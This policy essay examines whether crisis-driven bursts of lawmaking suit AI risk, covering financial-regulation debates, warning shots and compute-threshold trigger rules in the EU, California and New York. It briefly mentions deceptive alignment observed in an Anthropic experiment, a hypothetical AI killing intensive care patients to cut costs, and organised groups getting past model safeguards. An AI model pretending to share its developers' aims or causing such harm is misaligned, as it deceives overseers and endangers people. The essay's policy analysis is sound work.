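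An office that can handle twice its current workload will be full after one year if the workload doubles every year and capacity stays the same. A tool that triples everyone's output postpones that to about 2.6 years. If capacity instead grows by 50% a year, without the one-off gain from the tool, the office is full after about 2.4 years. It avoids a shortfall only if capacity grows at least as fast as the workload.

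AI tools might help governments keep up with AI capability better than hiring could, because the tools improve as AI does. But lobbyists and members of the public can also use them to send more comments and propose more amendments. Any gain is also limited to work that software can do, and politicians still have to spend their own time on votes and negotiations.

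## Whether lawmaking in bursts suits AI risk

Lawmaking in bursts may suit AI risks whose harms are small or easy to repair, because a slow response to them matters little. It may fail badly when the first serious incident does permanent damage. Researchers have long argued over the merits of this kind of lawmaking in other fields, most of all in finance, where major laws often follow a crisis.

### What friction and delay are good for

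Democracies deliberately build some friction into their institutions to prevent the arbitrary use of power, as Shafi and Mallinson explain in *Evaluating Punctuated Equilibrium Dynamics within a Crisis Context*.

Requiring strong evidence before acting can also filter out false alarms. Suppose officials get one reading of a danger each month. When nothing is wrong, the readings vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A government that acted on any reading above 1 would respond to about two false alarms a year, while one that waited for a reading above 3 would respond to one about every 62 years. But if a real danger raised the average reading to 2, the first government would act after 1.2 months on average and the second after 6.3. Whether the extra five months are worth it depends on how much harm the danger does in that time and how much harm a mistaken law would do.

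AI does cause false alarms. Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* describes the worldwide coverage of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as a self-reinforcing reaction to a fairly marginal technical event.

Delay also gives researchers time to find out what is going wrong. At a conference that Bracy (2026) covered in *AI risks are here*, Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute gave the example of social media, where it took whistleblowers and companies' internal studies to produce enough evidence of harm to children to support action. Private conversations between a child and a chatbot are even harder to study. However, waiting helps only if someone collects the evidence, and findings about last year's chatbots may not apply well to this year's.

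The most important argument for bursts is that reforms blocked by ordinary politics can pass during a crisis. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, builds on the economist Mancur Olson's theory that small, well-funded groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones. In finance, banks are organised in a way that investors are not. Coffee (2012) argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* that a major crisis interrupts the banks' dominance because it encourages "political entrepreneurs" to bear the cost of organising everyone else. Nohrstedt (2022) writes in *The transformative potential of disasters* that disasters can also bring new people into policymaking or give officials temporary powers.

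In Germany, for example, a law to protect meat industry workers reached the government's agenda in July 2020, after a series of COVID-19 outbreaks among them. *Relational Coupling of Multiple Streams* (Möck, Vogeler and colleagues, 2023) examines the debate in the German media and concludes that the outbreaks alone cannot explain why the law reached the agenda. People first had to draw attention to the problem, then connect it to a policy and to the politics of the moment.

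Other disasters have led to much less change. China has never permanently banned live poultry sales nationwide, even though they threaten public health and senior politicians have supported a ban. In *The Multiple Streams Framework in a Nondemocracy*, Van den Dool (2023) attributes this to technical obstacles, cost and existing norms. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet societies have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic, according to the essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk*.

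### The dispute over financial law after crises

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, is much less enthusiastic about laws that follow a crisis. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she argues that Congress passes major financial laws after crises, when it knows little about what went wrong, and adopts ready-made solutions that often fit the problem badly. She thinks these laws inevitably have flaws because markets are so uncertain, and that American institutions make the flaws hard to correct.

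One of Romano's main examples is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at large companies. Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that the act's auditing rules came from proposals that had minimal support from research and that their supporters had been promoting for some time. The rules also made no apparent difference to how well financial institutions withstood the 2007–2009 crisis.

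Congress responded to that crisis with the 848-page Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required federal agencies to write 400 sets of rules and carry out 87 studies. By the act's first anniversary, the agencies had missed 104 deadlines. A burst of lawmaking can therefore move the backlog from the legislature to the regulators. A Chapman Law Review article, *Dodd-Frank* (2013), compared the act with the four root causes of the crisis it identified. It concluded that the act made some progress but was more an intricate reaction to the last crisis than a concise attempt to correct basic flaws.

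In *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, Romano (2024) also tested whether crisis laws differ from others, using a list of 25 important American banking laws from 1927 to 2010. Ten count as crisis-driven because Congress passed them during one of three banking crises or within two years of its end. The regression results imply that Congress passed an important banking law in 10 of 21 crisis-period years (48%) and 12 of 63 other years (19%).

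This association depends heavily on the savings and loan crisis of 1984–1991, which accounts for six of the ten crisis laws. Without that period, the figures are 4 of 11 years and 12 of 63, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Crisis laws also led to more regulation. In *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Romano (2024) searched federal banking regulations and counted the words thought to impose binding constraints on firms.

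| | After crisis laws | After other laws |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in restrictive words within one year | 17.3% (6 laws) | 3.2% (11 laws) |
| Growth in restrictive words within two years | 25.5% (5 laws) | 10.3% (11 laws) |

With so few laws, the two-year difference is only weakly significant. The effect also varied greatly between crises. Restrictive words grew by about 12% a year around the Great Depression and 11% around the crisis that began in 2007, but only 2% around the savings and loan crisis, which produced the most laws.

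Romano accepts that more regulation is not necessarily worse. A rule that makes a crisis less likely or less severe may well be worth its cost. The figures show that Congress does more after a crisis, but they don't measure whether the results are better.

Coffee agrees that reform laws often have flaws but thinks the flaws are usually corrected quickly. In his view, the greater danger is that the reform does not last. After a crisis, organised interests regain their influence, and weak implementation, lax enforcement and partial repeal follow. Coffee calls this pattern the regulatory sine curve.

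In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, Coffee (2018) traces the pattern to the South Sea Bubble of 1720. Under Dodd-Frank, regulators drafted elaborate rules on bankers' incentive pay but never adopted them. The act also placed financial institutions with assets of $50 billion or more under close supervision, and Congress later raised the threshold to $250 billion. Coffee thinks the original threshold was probably too low and the new one may be too high. Europe reformed more slowly but retreated far less, possibly because no single party or election can change the direction of the European Union.

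Romano expects crisis laws to be hard to remove, while Coffee expects them to weaken over time. Romano's word counts support the first view, since the few declines in regulation were soon reversed. But the counts do not measure lax enforcement, which is one of the main ways Coffee expects reform to fail. Both may be right if the rules remain in place but regulators stop applying them strictly.

Coffee and Romano also disagree about how fast mistakes are corrected. Sarbanes-Oxley led to audits of internal controls that proved too costly for smaller companies. Coffee points out that a regulator relaxed its rule in 2006, four years after the act. Romano emphasises that Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest firms. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013), Romano also replies that Congress had to force the regulator to act. Even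 four years would be a long time to leave a mistake in an AI law.

Coffee's claim that comprehensive reform is possible only after a market collapse is hard to test because people can disagree about what counts as comprehensive. Fifteen of Romano's 25 banking laws passed outside a crisis, although they added much less regulation on average than the others. American states have also passed laws on frontier AI without a disaster. So legislatures can pass some reforms without a crisis, though perhaps not the strictest ones.

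A crisis doesn't guarantee a strong response, either. The New Republic's *A Wasted Crisis?* describes a book by the political scientists Nolan McCarty, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who see Dodd-Frank as part of a long pattern of weak responses, with the New Deal as the exception. The response may also be slow. Congress passed the Securities Act in 1933, almost four years after the stock market crash, and Coffee notes that the law had to wait for President Roosevelt to take office.

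Even a well-designed response can come at the wrong time. *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles* (2013) argues that stricter rules during or just after a financial crisis may reduce lending when the economy most needs it. Similarly, if a government restricted advanced AI models after a cyberattack, defenders could lose the tools they need to find other weaknesses.

### Overreaction and policy disasters

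Political scientists use the term "policy overreaction" for a response whose costs are out of proportion to its benefits. They have traditionally treated it as a mistake, but Maor argues in *Disproportionate Policy Response by Design* that governments sometimes overreact or underreact on purpose. Maor suggests that the American, British and eurozone central banks may have done this in the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and adds that disproportionate responses can sometimes achieve their goals.

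Deliberately overreacting could make sense for AI, because a law that goes further than current pressure requires can make up for some of the delay before it applies. The argument is weaker for a law that is merely strict, because a strict rule about the wrong danger won't become more useful by the time it takes effect.

The political scientist E. J. Fagan has studied whether slow and uneven policymaking leads to more disasters. *Political Institutions, Punctuated Equilibrium Theory, and Policy Disasters* (Fagan 2023) defines a policy disaster as an avoidable, unintended and extremely bad outcome of policy. The theory is that errors accumulate in governments that receive poor information or find it hard to act, much as the backlog does in the threshold model. The 2021 version of the paper distinguishes disasters of negligence, when a government fails to act, from disasters caused by mistakes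 in its policies.

Fagan tested this with data on financial crises and on natural and technological disasters in 70 countries over 60 years. Policy matters even for natural disasters, since the damage an earthquake does depends partly on building codes and emergency planning. The risk of disaster tended to be higher in countries where information flowed less freely and in countries with more veto players, meaning people or institutions whose consent is needed to change policy. Fagan expected information to matter more than veto players.

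This is evidence against the idea that friction mainly stops bad laws. If it did, countries with more veto players should have had fewer disasters. However, the study tests institutions that should make policy more uneven, not the unevenness itself. Countries with freer information also tend to be richer, and wealth protects people from disasters in other ways, so the effect of institutions is hard to isolate.

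It is also uncertain whether poor information leads to larger bursts. Bad news reaches leaders less easily in autocracies than in democracies, but there is only limited evidence that bursts of policy change are more intense in China, according to *What Do We Know about the Punctuated Equilibrium Theory in China?* (van den Dool and Li, 2023), which reviewed 88 articles in Chinese and did find such bursts.

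If Fagan is right about information, governments could reduce the risk of an AI disaster without making laws easier to pass. They would need to learn more about the newest systems, and AI developers currently hold much of the evidence.

### The debate over AI warning shots

Many people who worry about AI hope that a smaller disaster, or warning shot, will bring regulation before a much larger one. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* compares a warning shot to a blood test. The author knew that a diet was unhealthy but changed it only after seeing alarming results. Early arguments about AI safety often assumed there would be no such warning. *Preparing for a warning shot* says that assumption is weaker now, partly because AI systems are good at some things and bad at others, but that almost nobody is preparing for a warning shot.

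Holly Elmore is the founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development. In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) argues that campaigners cannot rely on a warning shot to persuade people for them. Unless people already understand the risk, she argues, an AI disaster will usually lead to confusion, misplaced blame, or acceptance of the tragedy as normal.

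Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive care patients to minimise costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and people who accept the finding still disagree about what to do.

Elmore says an incident can work as a warning only if people already know that such an event would confirm the danger, recognise it quickly and see what to do next. Experts themselves have failed this test. Many in AI safety had agreed that deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, would be a reason to stop. When it appeared in an Anthropic experiment, they argued about whether it was what they had meant. The writer Gwern points out that a warning shot is a conclusion rather than an observation,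 so one person may see a warning where another sees a minor bug.

Several readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Elmore's post appeared, defended a more modest version of the idea. One suggested hoping for windows of opportunity instead of disasters. Groups could prepare by writing complete policy proposals, building relationships with officials, and avoiding statements that would damage their credibility now but seem reasonable after an incident. Elmore agreed with these suggestions but insisted that somebody still has to persuade the public beforehand.

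The remaining disagreement is largely about credibility. A group that saves its strongest claims for a crisis may have more influence then, but the public will be less prepared to understand the crisis. If no usable crisis comes, the group will have kept quiet for nothing. Another reader pointed to ChatGPT's release as a shock that set off a flurry of policymaking, "even though not much ended up sticking". That understates the effect in Europe, where the rules for general-purpose models are still in force.

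Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues more broadly against relying on wake-up calls. His opening example, the Maginot Line, shows that a country can recognize a threat and still prepare for it in the wrong way. France worked harder to complete the line as Germany became more threatening in the 1930s. It could have stopped an attack like those of the First World War, but in 1940 the German army went around it.

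Leicht also expects near misses to attract little attention. For example, a laboratory assistant that gives almost correct instructions for making a weapon would not make national headlines. The break-ins of 2026 are partial evidence against this, since they did limited damage and still led to lawsuits and Senate negotiations, though not to a federal law.

When serious harm occurs, people may not connect it with AI until it is too late. Leicht points out that a cyberattack carried out with AI help may look like the work of unusually capable hackers, so governments may respond by improving cybersecurity and do nothing about AI models. Investigators may need years to establish where a pathogen came from. By then, attention will have shifted to other issues and AI will have advanced much further.

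The first AI event to dominate politics may also concern a lesser problem, such as a deepfake that causes a stock market panic. Developers have strong incentives to prevent the worst harms, so a minor harm that nobody expected may happen first. Leicht thinks the first shock will matter most, because afterwards politicians will have taken sides and passed laws. He recommends investing in ways to trace harm to AI, and building alliances with groups such as unions that may become influential after an unexpected event.

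Governments will probably have more than one chance to act on AI. They acted on companion chatbots, and then on AI-enabled hacking, after ChatGPT had already put AI on the agenda. But early decisions can shape later ones, as when other states copied New York's and California's chatbot laws.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives a longer list of conditions for an event to produce an effective response. The event must be likely, happen early enough, be sudden, surprise people and make a strong impression. People must attribute it to AI and turn against further AI development as a result, and a workable policy must be ready. The essay concludes that there may well be no warning shot that meets these conditions.

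A pandemic would make a strong impression, but people might not attribute it to AI, and they might want more AI to help develop vaccines. It could also keep governments too busy to regulate AI while development continued. This fits the finding by Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues that economic crises made policy change in several fields more incremental.

A cyberattack on essential services would be easier to notice. In 2021, an attack on the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline led to fuel shortages and panic buying in the southeastern United States, although it never reached the pipeline's control systems. A more sophisticated attack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015 but made little lasting impression abroad. According to the essay, these cases suggest that disruption to everyday life matters more than technical sophistication in attracting attention.

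The essay sets a high standard because it supports halting development of more advanced general AI. If people respond to an attack by protecting water systems better, the response fails by that standard because it doesn't turn them against AI development. A government that mainly wants to prevent the next attack could reasonably count the same response as a success.

### Which AI risks bursts can handle

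Bursts of lawmaking are most useful when a limited harm comes before the worst one and leaves enough time to act. AI risks differ greatly in this respect. The response times below are rough judgements based on how each kind of harm unfolds.

| Type of risk | Likely warning | Do bursts fit? | Response time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent harms from which society can recover | Many similar incidents | Fairly well | Duties in force within about a year |
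| Rare catastrophes | Perhaps none | Badly | Duties in force before the first catastrophe |
| Gradual loss of human influence | No single event | Badly | Possibly several years, but before the loss is hard to reverse |
| Misuse hidden by safeguards | Blocked attempts and test results | Badly | Duties in force beforehand, and emergency action within hours or days |

**Frequent and recoverable harms.** Deepfakes, fraud and harmful chatbot conversations can devastate victims, but society can recover and improve its rules. Repeated incidents also make a mistaken explanation easier to correct. Harm to children is especially likely to produce a response because, as the Oxford policy fellow Gill Whitehead said at the conference Bracy covered, society has a very low tolerance for it.

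Harm still accumulates while lawmakers delay. If incidents start at a rate of 100 a year and the rate doubles annually, about 144 will have occurred after 12 months, 770 after 32 months and 1,690 after 44 months. New York's 12-month response to the chatbot lawsuit is tolerable by this standard, but a lag as long as the EU's for general-purpose models would allow many times more harm.

Aviation shows how much people can learn from accidents. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, credits exhaustive investigations of every plane crash with keeping fatal accidents below one per 20 million flight hours. It contrasts this with AI systems that behave in ways nobody predicted. A burst of lawmaking may create an investigating agency, but the improvement comes from the agency's steady work after every crash, so aviation is not really an example of success through bursts.

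**Rare catastrophes.** The main question is whether a recognisable warning will come first. Suppose warnings occur at a rate of λ a year and catastrophes at a rate of μ, independently of each other, and a law takes L years to apply after the first warning. The chance that the law applies before the first catastrophe is

P = λ / (λ + μ) × e^(−μL)

The fraction is the chance that a warning comes first. The other term is the chance that no catastrophe follows while the government prepares its response. The rates in the table are invented, but the two lags come from New York's companion law and the EU's duties for general-purpose models.

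| Average time between warnings | Average time between catastrophes | Law applies after 12 months | Law applies after 32 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 years | 86% | 80% |
| 10 years | 20 years | 63% | 58% |
| 2 years | 2 years | 30% | 13% |

The second row could represent a world where warnings occur every two years but officials recognise only one in five. Failing to recognise warnings lowers the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points, while the longer lag lowers it by only 5 or 6. If catastrophes are as frequent as warnings, even an instant response to the first warning would come too late half the time. Some protection against catastrophes that society cannot recover from therefore has to be in place before an incident occurs.

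The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the law works and that the risk of a catastrophe stays constant as AI becomes more capable. But a government might prevent some catastrophes without passing a new law.

If humans lose influence to AI gradually, lawmakers may have plenty of time but no event that prompts them to act. Leicht expects AI to reduce employment a little at a time, with fewer new jobs each year and no month bad enough to make headlines. By the time job losses are large enough to change politics, the harm that policy was supposed to prevent will already have happened.

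Organisations can lose control gradually too. Strait warned that using AI to improve efficiency can remove something an organisation needed, including oversight. The US military's Maven Smart System, which uses AI to analyse battlefield information, has an estimated 80,000 users. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, computer vision made targeting ten times as fast, and language models then made it five times faster again. The combined 50-fold increase leaves people much less time to question each decision, but it arrived in stages over several years.

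In the threshold model, such a trend eventually produces a response only if people keep comparing the present with the starting point. They may instead get used to each new level. Suppose the share of decisions made by AI rises by one percentage point a month and the threshold is 3 points. If people compare each month only with the one before, the pressure never exceeds 1 point. After 44 months, AI's share has risen by 44 points without triggering a response.

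A government could take several years to respond and still be in time, as long as it acts while people have the skills and authority to take decisions back from AI systems. Nobody knows when people could lose that ability, so waiting for clear evidence of dependence is risky.

Good safeguards prevent harm, but they also prevent the small incidents that would show how dangerous a model could be without them. Leicht argues that if safeguards stop casual criminals, the first successful misuse may come from a determined group that has found an unusual weakness or stolen a model, and that could do far more damage than casual criminals.

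Suppose that 1,000 amateurs and 5 organised groups try to misuse a model each year. Without safeguards, 5% of the amateurs and half of the groups succeed, for an average of 52.5 successes a year. Safeguards reduce the success rates to 0.01% and 20%, so the average falls to 1.1. But organised groups now account for 91% of the successes, up from 5%, and the public may see no incidents for months before a serious one.

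If safeguards stopped most attacks, a legislature that counted only the successful ones would conclude that the danger had almost disappeared. It would need to know about blocked attempts and failed safety tests to judge whether the safeguards were likely to hold. Duties to maintain the safeguards must also apply before the safeguards fail, because a law passed afterwards would come too late to prevent the first serious attack.

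Once safeguards have failed, officials may have only hours or days to limit the damage. Whitehead cited Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed within 48 hours, although AI did not cause its failure. No legislature can be expected to design a response in that time. Officials need to already have the power to restrict access to a model or disconnect an affected service, and enough technical knowledge to tell whether doing so would help.

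## Rules that adjust without a new law

When a legislature passes a law on AI, it can also provide for some later changes. It can write a trigger rule, which changes duties when a measured quantity crosses a set level, or authorise an agency to update the details. Either way, those changes do not need a place on the legislative agenda.

In the earlier worked case, where capability rises by 0.5 units a month, a 12-month delay left the law an average of 7.5 units behind. Cutting the delay to one month would reduce the gap to 2 units, but only if the quantity in the rule captures all of the progress. If it captured only half, the other half would build up at 0.25 units a month, and after about two years the law would be as far behind as it was with the 12-month delay.

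### An American trigger with a long record

A trigger rule needs a quantity to measure, a threshold, someone to certify that the quantity has crossed it, a duty that follows, and a way to switch off. The US extended unemployment benefits programme, which Congress created in 1970, has all of these and has operated through several recessions.

The programme gives unemployed people up to 13 more weeks of payments after their regular benefits run out. Its basic trigger uses the insured unemployment rate, the number of people claiming regular benefits as a share of jobs covered by unemployment insurance. A state's 13-week average rate must be at least 5% and at least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the previous two years. Payments start in the third week after the rate qualifies and stop in the third week after it no longer does, but they continue in the state for at least 13 weeks.

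Congress could not vote that quickly, but the programme was still late in the recession that began in December 2007. When Congress passed a separate emergency extension at the end of June 2008, the automatic extension was running in only a few states. The insured rate leaves out people who have used up their regular benefits and people who never qualified. In 2009 it peaked at about 5% nationally, while the total unemployment rate was above 9%.

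States could choose an additional trigger based on total unemployment, which requires a rate of at least 6.5% that is also at least 110% of the rate in either of the two previous years. Many had not adopted it, partly because they normally paid half the cost of the extended benefits. After Congress agreed in February 2009 to pay the full cost temporarily, more than twenty states adopted it.

That comparison with earlier years could then have ended the payments too soon. Suppose a state has 10% unemployment now, had 10% a year ago and 9.5% two years ago. It would need a rate of at least 10.45% to qualify, so payments would stop even with unemployment still at 10%. In December 2010 Congress let states look back three years instead of two. If the rate three years ago was 6%, the state would need only 6.6%, so its payments would continue.

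The trigger worked much better in 2020, when claims rose so steeply that most states qualified by the summer. But in a slower and longer recession, Congress had to correct both the indicator and the comparison. An AI trigger could have the same weakness if its indicator hardly registers the way capability improves.

### The EU's compute threshold

The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", those that could do serious harm across the EU market. It presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The table compares this rule with the basic American one.

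| Part of the rule | US extended benefits | EU rule for systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Insured unemployment rate | Total computing used in training |
| Level | 5%, and 120% of the earlier average | More than 10^25 operations |
| Who certifies | State officials | The developer, who notifies the Commission |
| What follows | Up to 13 more weeks of benefits | Model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
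| How it ends | The rate falls back | The Commission accepts a rebuttal or raises the level |

A major advantage of computing power as an indicator is that developers know it in advance. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that training a large model takes considerable planning and that the developer allocates the computing power at the start. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The rule can therefore begin to apply before the model exists, which a test of abilities cannot do.

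A developer can argue in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk even though it meets the threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the extra duties end once the Commission tells the developer that it accepts the argument. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so prolonging the argument does not postpone them.

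The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but has to give new reasons. This power partly makes up for the crudeness of a single threshold, but each designation requires an official decision.

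Unlike unemployment, the total computing used to train a model never falls. A model that crosses the threshold therefore stays covered by the rule, however ordinary it becomes, unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal or changes the threshold.

### Whether the Commission has moved the line

The Act lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, which amends details of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. The Commission consults national experts and adopts the text. Either the European Parliament or the Council of member states can then block it within three months, or six if they extend the period. Under the Act, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art (European Commission, *Article 51*).

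The Commission had not changed the threshold by 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text on that page, which still has 10^25. The Act had been in force for almost two years by then. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in July 2025 many people already considered the threshold outdated, and that the Commission planned to brief member states in September on changing it. The following February, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among its lower-priority work. But in April, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to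 pass the threshold within months.

The objection period lasts only a few months, so the formal procedure does not explain this delay. Part of the reason may be that "when necessary" sets no deadline. EU legislators do sometimes set one. A provision in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 on high-risk AI systems that product safety laws already cover.

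People who agree that the level is out of date may also disagree about which way to move it. France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Commission's guidance also supports raising it, because it describes the target as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. As the leading developers use more computing power, a fixed level includes a growing number of models that are no longer close to the most advanced.

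However, Article 51 also mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason for changing the level, and these can justify lowering it. Better training methods let a developer reach the same ability with less computing power, so the level has to fall if the rule is to keep covering models with an ability that worries a government, such as breaking into computer networks.

The two aims can require very different thresholds. Suppose the most advanced models use four times as much computing power each year, while the amount needed for a given ability halves every eight months. After three years, a threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models would have to rise from 10^25 to 6.4 × 10^26. A threshold meant to catch every model as able as a 10^25 model was at the start would have to fall to about 4.4 × 10^23, less than a thousandth of the other threshold.

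Legislators could write either rate of change into the law, much as many countries adjust pensions for inflation. But they would first have to choose an aim. Also, no formula for a training threshold would account for gains from using more computing power when a model runs.

### What California and New York delegated

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The strictest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Neither state gave an agency as much power over these definitions as the Commission has over the EU's.

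An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The legislature removed that power. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes, which take effect only if legislators adopt them, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

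The department must make recommendations every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires it to consider whether developers could tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders could verify that. These are sensible tests of an indicator, and computing power meets the first more easily than the second.

A recommendation does little to shorten the legislative process. California laws without an urgency clause normally take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass. Even if legislators accepted the first recommendations immediately, the new definitions would apply from January 2028, a year after the recommendations were due.

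New York gave its regulator more discretion. The RAISE Act sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which may adopt regulations to implement the law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the department may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could therefore ask developers for a new kind of safety information without waiting for the legislature.

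The 10^26 level, by contrast, is set in the statute. From 2028 the office must publish a yearly report that includes any recommended updates to the act (New York State Senate, 2026). That suggests legislators meant to keep decisions about the level for themselves.

The office will learn about changes that the public cannot see. Large developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months unless they agree on another schedule. A company that used a dangerous model only for its own research would still have to report on it. This information may be more valuable to an agency that can add reporting duties than the power to change a number in the rules.

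### Staying below the level

Any fixed level gives companies a reason to stay just under it. Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees, and unusually many French firms have 49. An AI developer could similarly stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and avoid both state laws, though its model would perform somewhat worse unless the developer made up the difference in another way.

A company can sometimes avoid a provider's duties by building on an existing model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the company could add 0.9 × 10^25 without taking on those duties, even if the result was considerably more capable. The guidelines are not legally binding, so the Commission can revise this fraction more easily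 than the threshold in the AI Act. The RAISE Act counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its compute limit, so it is harder for a developer to stay below the limit by splitting up one model's training.

The revenue test would also leave out a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell, even if it trained the most capable model in the world. A company whose sales rose from $100 million to $2 billion in a single year would not count as a large developer until the following January. New York originally defined large developers by computing power, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amended version uses California's revenue test instead. Revenue is easier to check, and the test exempts small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

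A company could also misreport its computing power, and regulators have limited means of finding out. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three civil society groups and several researchers wrote to EU leaders in November 2026, saying that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify reported computing power and test results. In the benefits programme, by contrast, state officials already hold the data on benefit claims that trigger payments.

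### Friction inside agencies

Delegation avoids a vote but leaves many other obstacles, including limited staff. The EU's unit for evaluating AI models had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Each rebuttal, designation or model evaluation takes some of their time. If dozens more models cross the threshold, the rule will apply to them automatically and create more of this work for the staff.

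The AI Office also prefers to begin with technical discussions with developers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls these its first tool of choice and says it may use its formal powers where they are not enough. Discussions may get results faster than a legal dispute, especially from companies that want to cooperate, but they add a stage before any binding decision.

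Technical standards for the Act show how long delegated work can take. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August. The first standard appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and the rest were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The delay was one reason legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so the experts' slow work took more of the legislature's time.

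The New York department has a better record on cybersecurity. It has been at the forefront of regulation in that field for almost a decade, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Its cybersecurity rules for financial companies took effect in 2017, and it later rewrote large parts of them without a new statute. It formally proposed the revision in November 2022, adopted it a year later and phased in the last duties by November 2025. The whole process took three years, which is no faster than many AI laws, although the department brought in some of the duties much sooner.

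Courts can also overturn an agency's rules. In 2014 New York's highest court struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks because the city's health board had made a policy choice that belonged to elected legislators. The RAISE Act expressly mentions additional reporting, so a regulation on reporting should be fairly safe from this objection, but one that changed who the act covers would be much more vulnerable to it.

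Elected politicians also keep some control. The governor of New York nominates the head of the department, and the European Parliament or the Council can revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts at any time. A special charge on developers will fund the New York office, which protects it from some budget disputes but makes it financially dependent on the industry it oversees. An agency that is free to adjust a rule can therefore weaken it as well as strengthen it, and an administration that dislikes the rule can let it go out of date.

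### Developers' own commitments

Several AI developers have adopted their own trigger rules, usually called if-then commitments. A company promises that if its tests show a model has a certain dangerous ability, it will add particular safeguards or pause until they are ready. These promises can be based directly on what a model can do rather than on how much computing power went into it. The company's staff can also revise the tests within weeks, faster than a legislature can change a law.

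Anthropic published an influential early version in September 2023. It defined levels of danger with matching safeguards, and the company promised to pause training if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its next level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant danger level, though it had not established that it had. The commitment therefore changed what the company did, at least when the required response was to add safeguards and go ahead with the release.

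In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which is strong evidence that a voluntary promise may not hold when keeping it could become very expensive. A company that pauses alone bears the whole cost, while its competitors can still build similar models. Anthropic's decision is weaker evidence about less expensive promises, such as running tests and publishing the results, and it cannot show what other companies would do.

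The company also certifies for itself whether the condition has been met. That judgment can be disputed, as when METR doubted whether Anthropic's July 2026 models were still below the early warning threshold. If the people who would have to slow down also decide whether the evidence is strong enough, a commitment can fail without anyone openly breaking it.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators and for an antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The waiver matters because competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. A shared commitment would spread the burden of a pause across the companies that joined, but not to those that stayed out. Constantin notes that Europe had already turned much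 of what Amodei wanted into law in August 2025.

California and New York have made developers' frameworks partly binding. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish (Mayer Brown, 2025), and so does New York's RAISE Act. The RAISE Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million in either state. That is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model, but a court case would also make the violation public.

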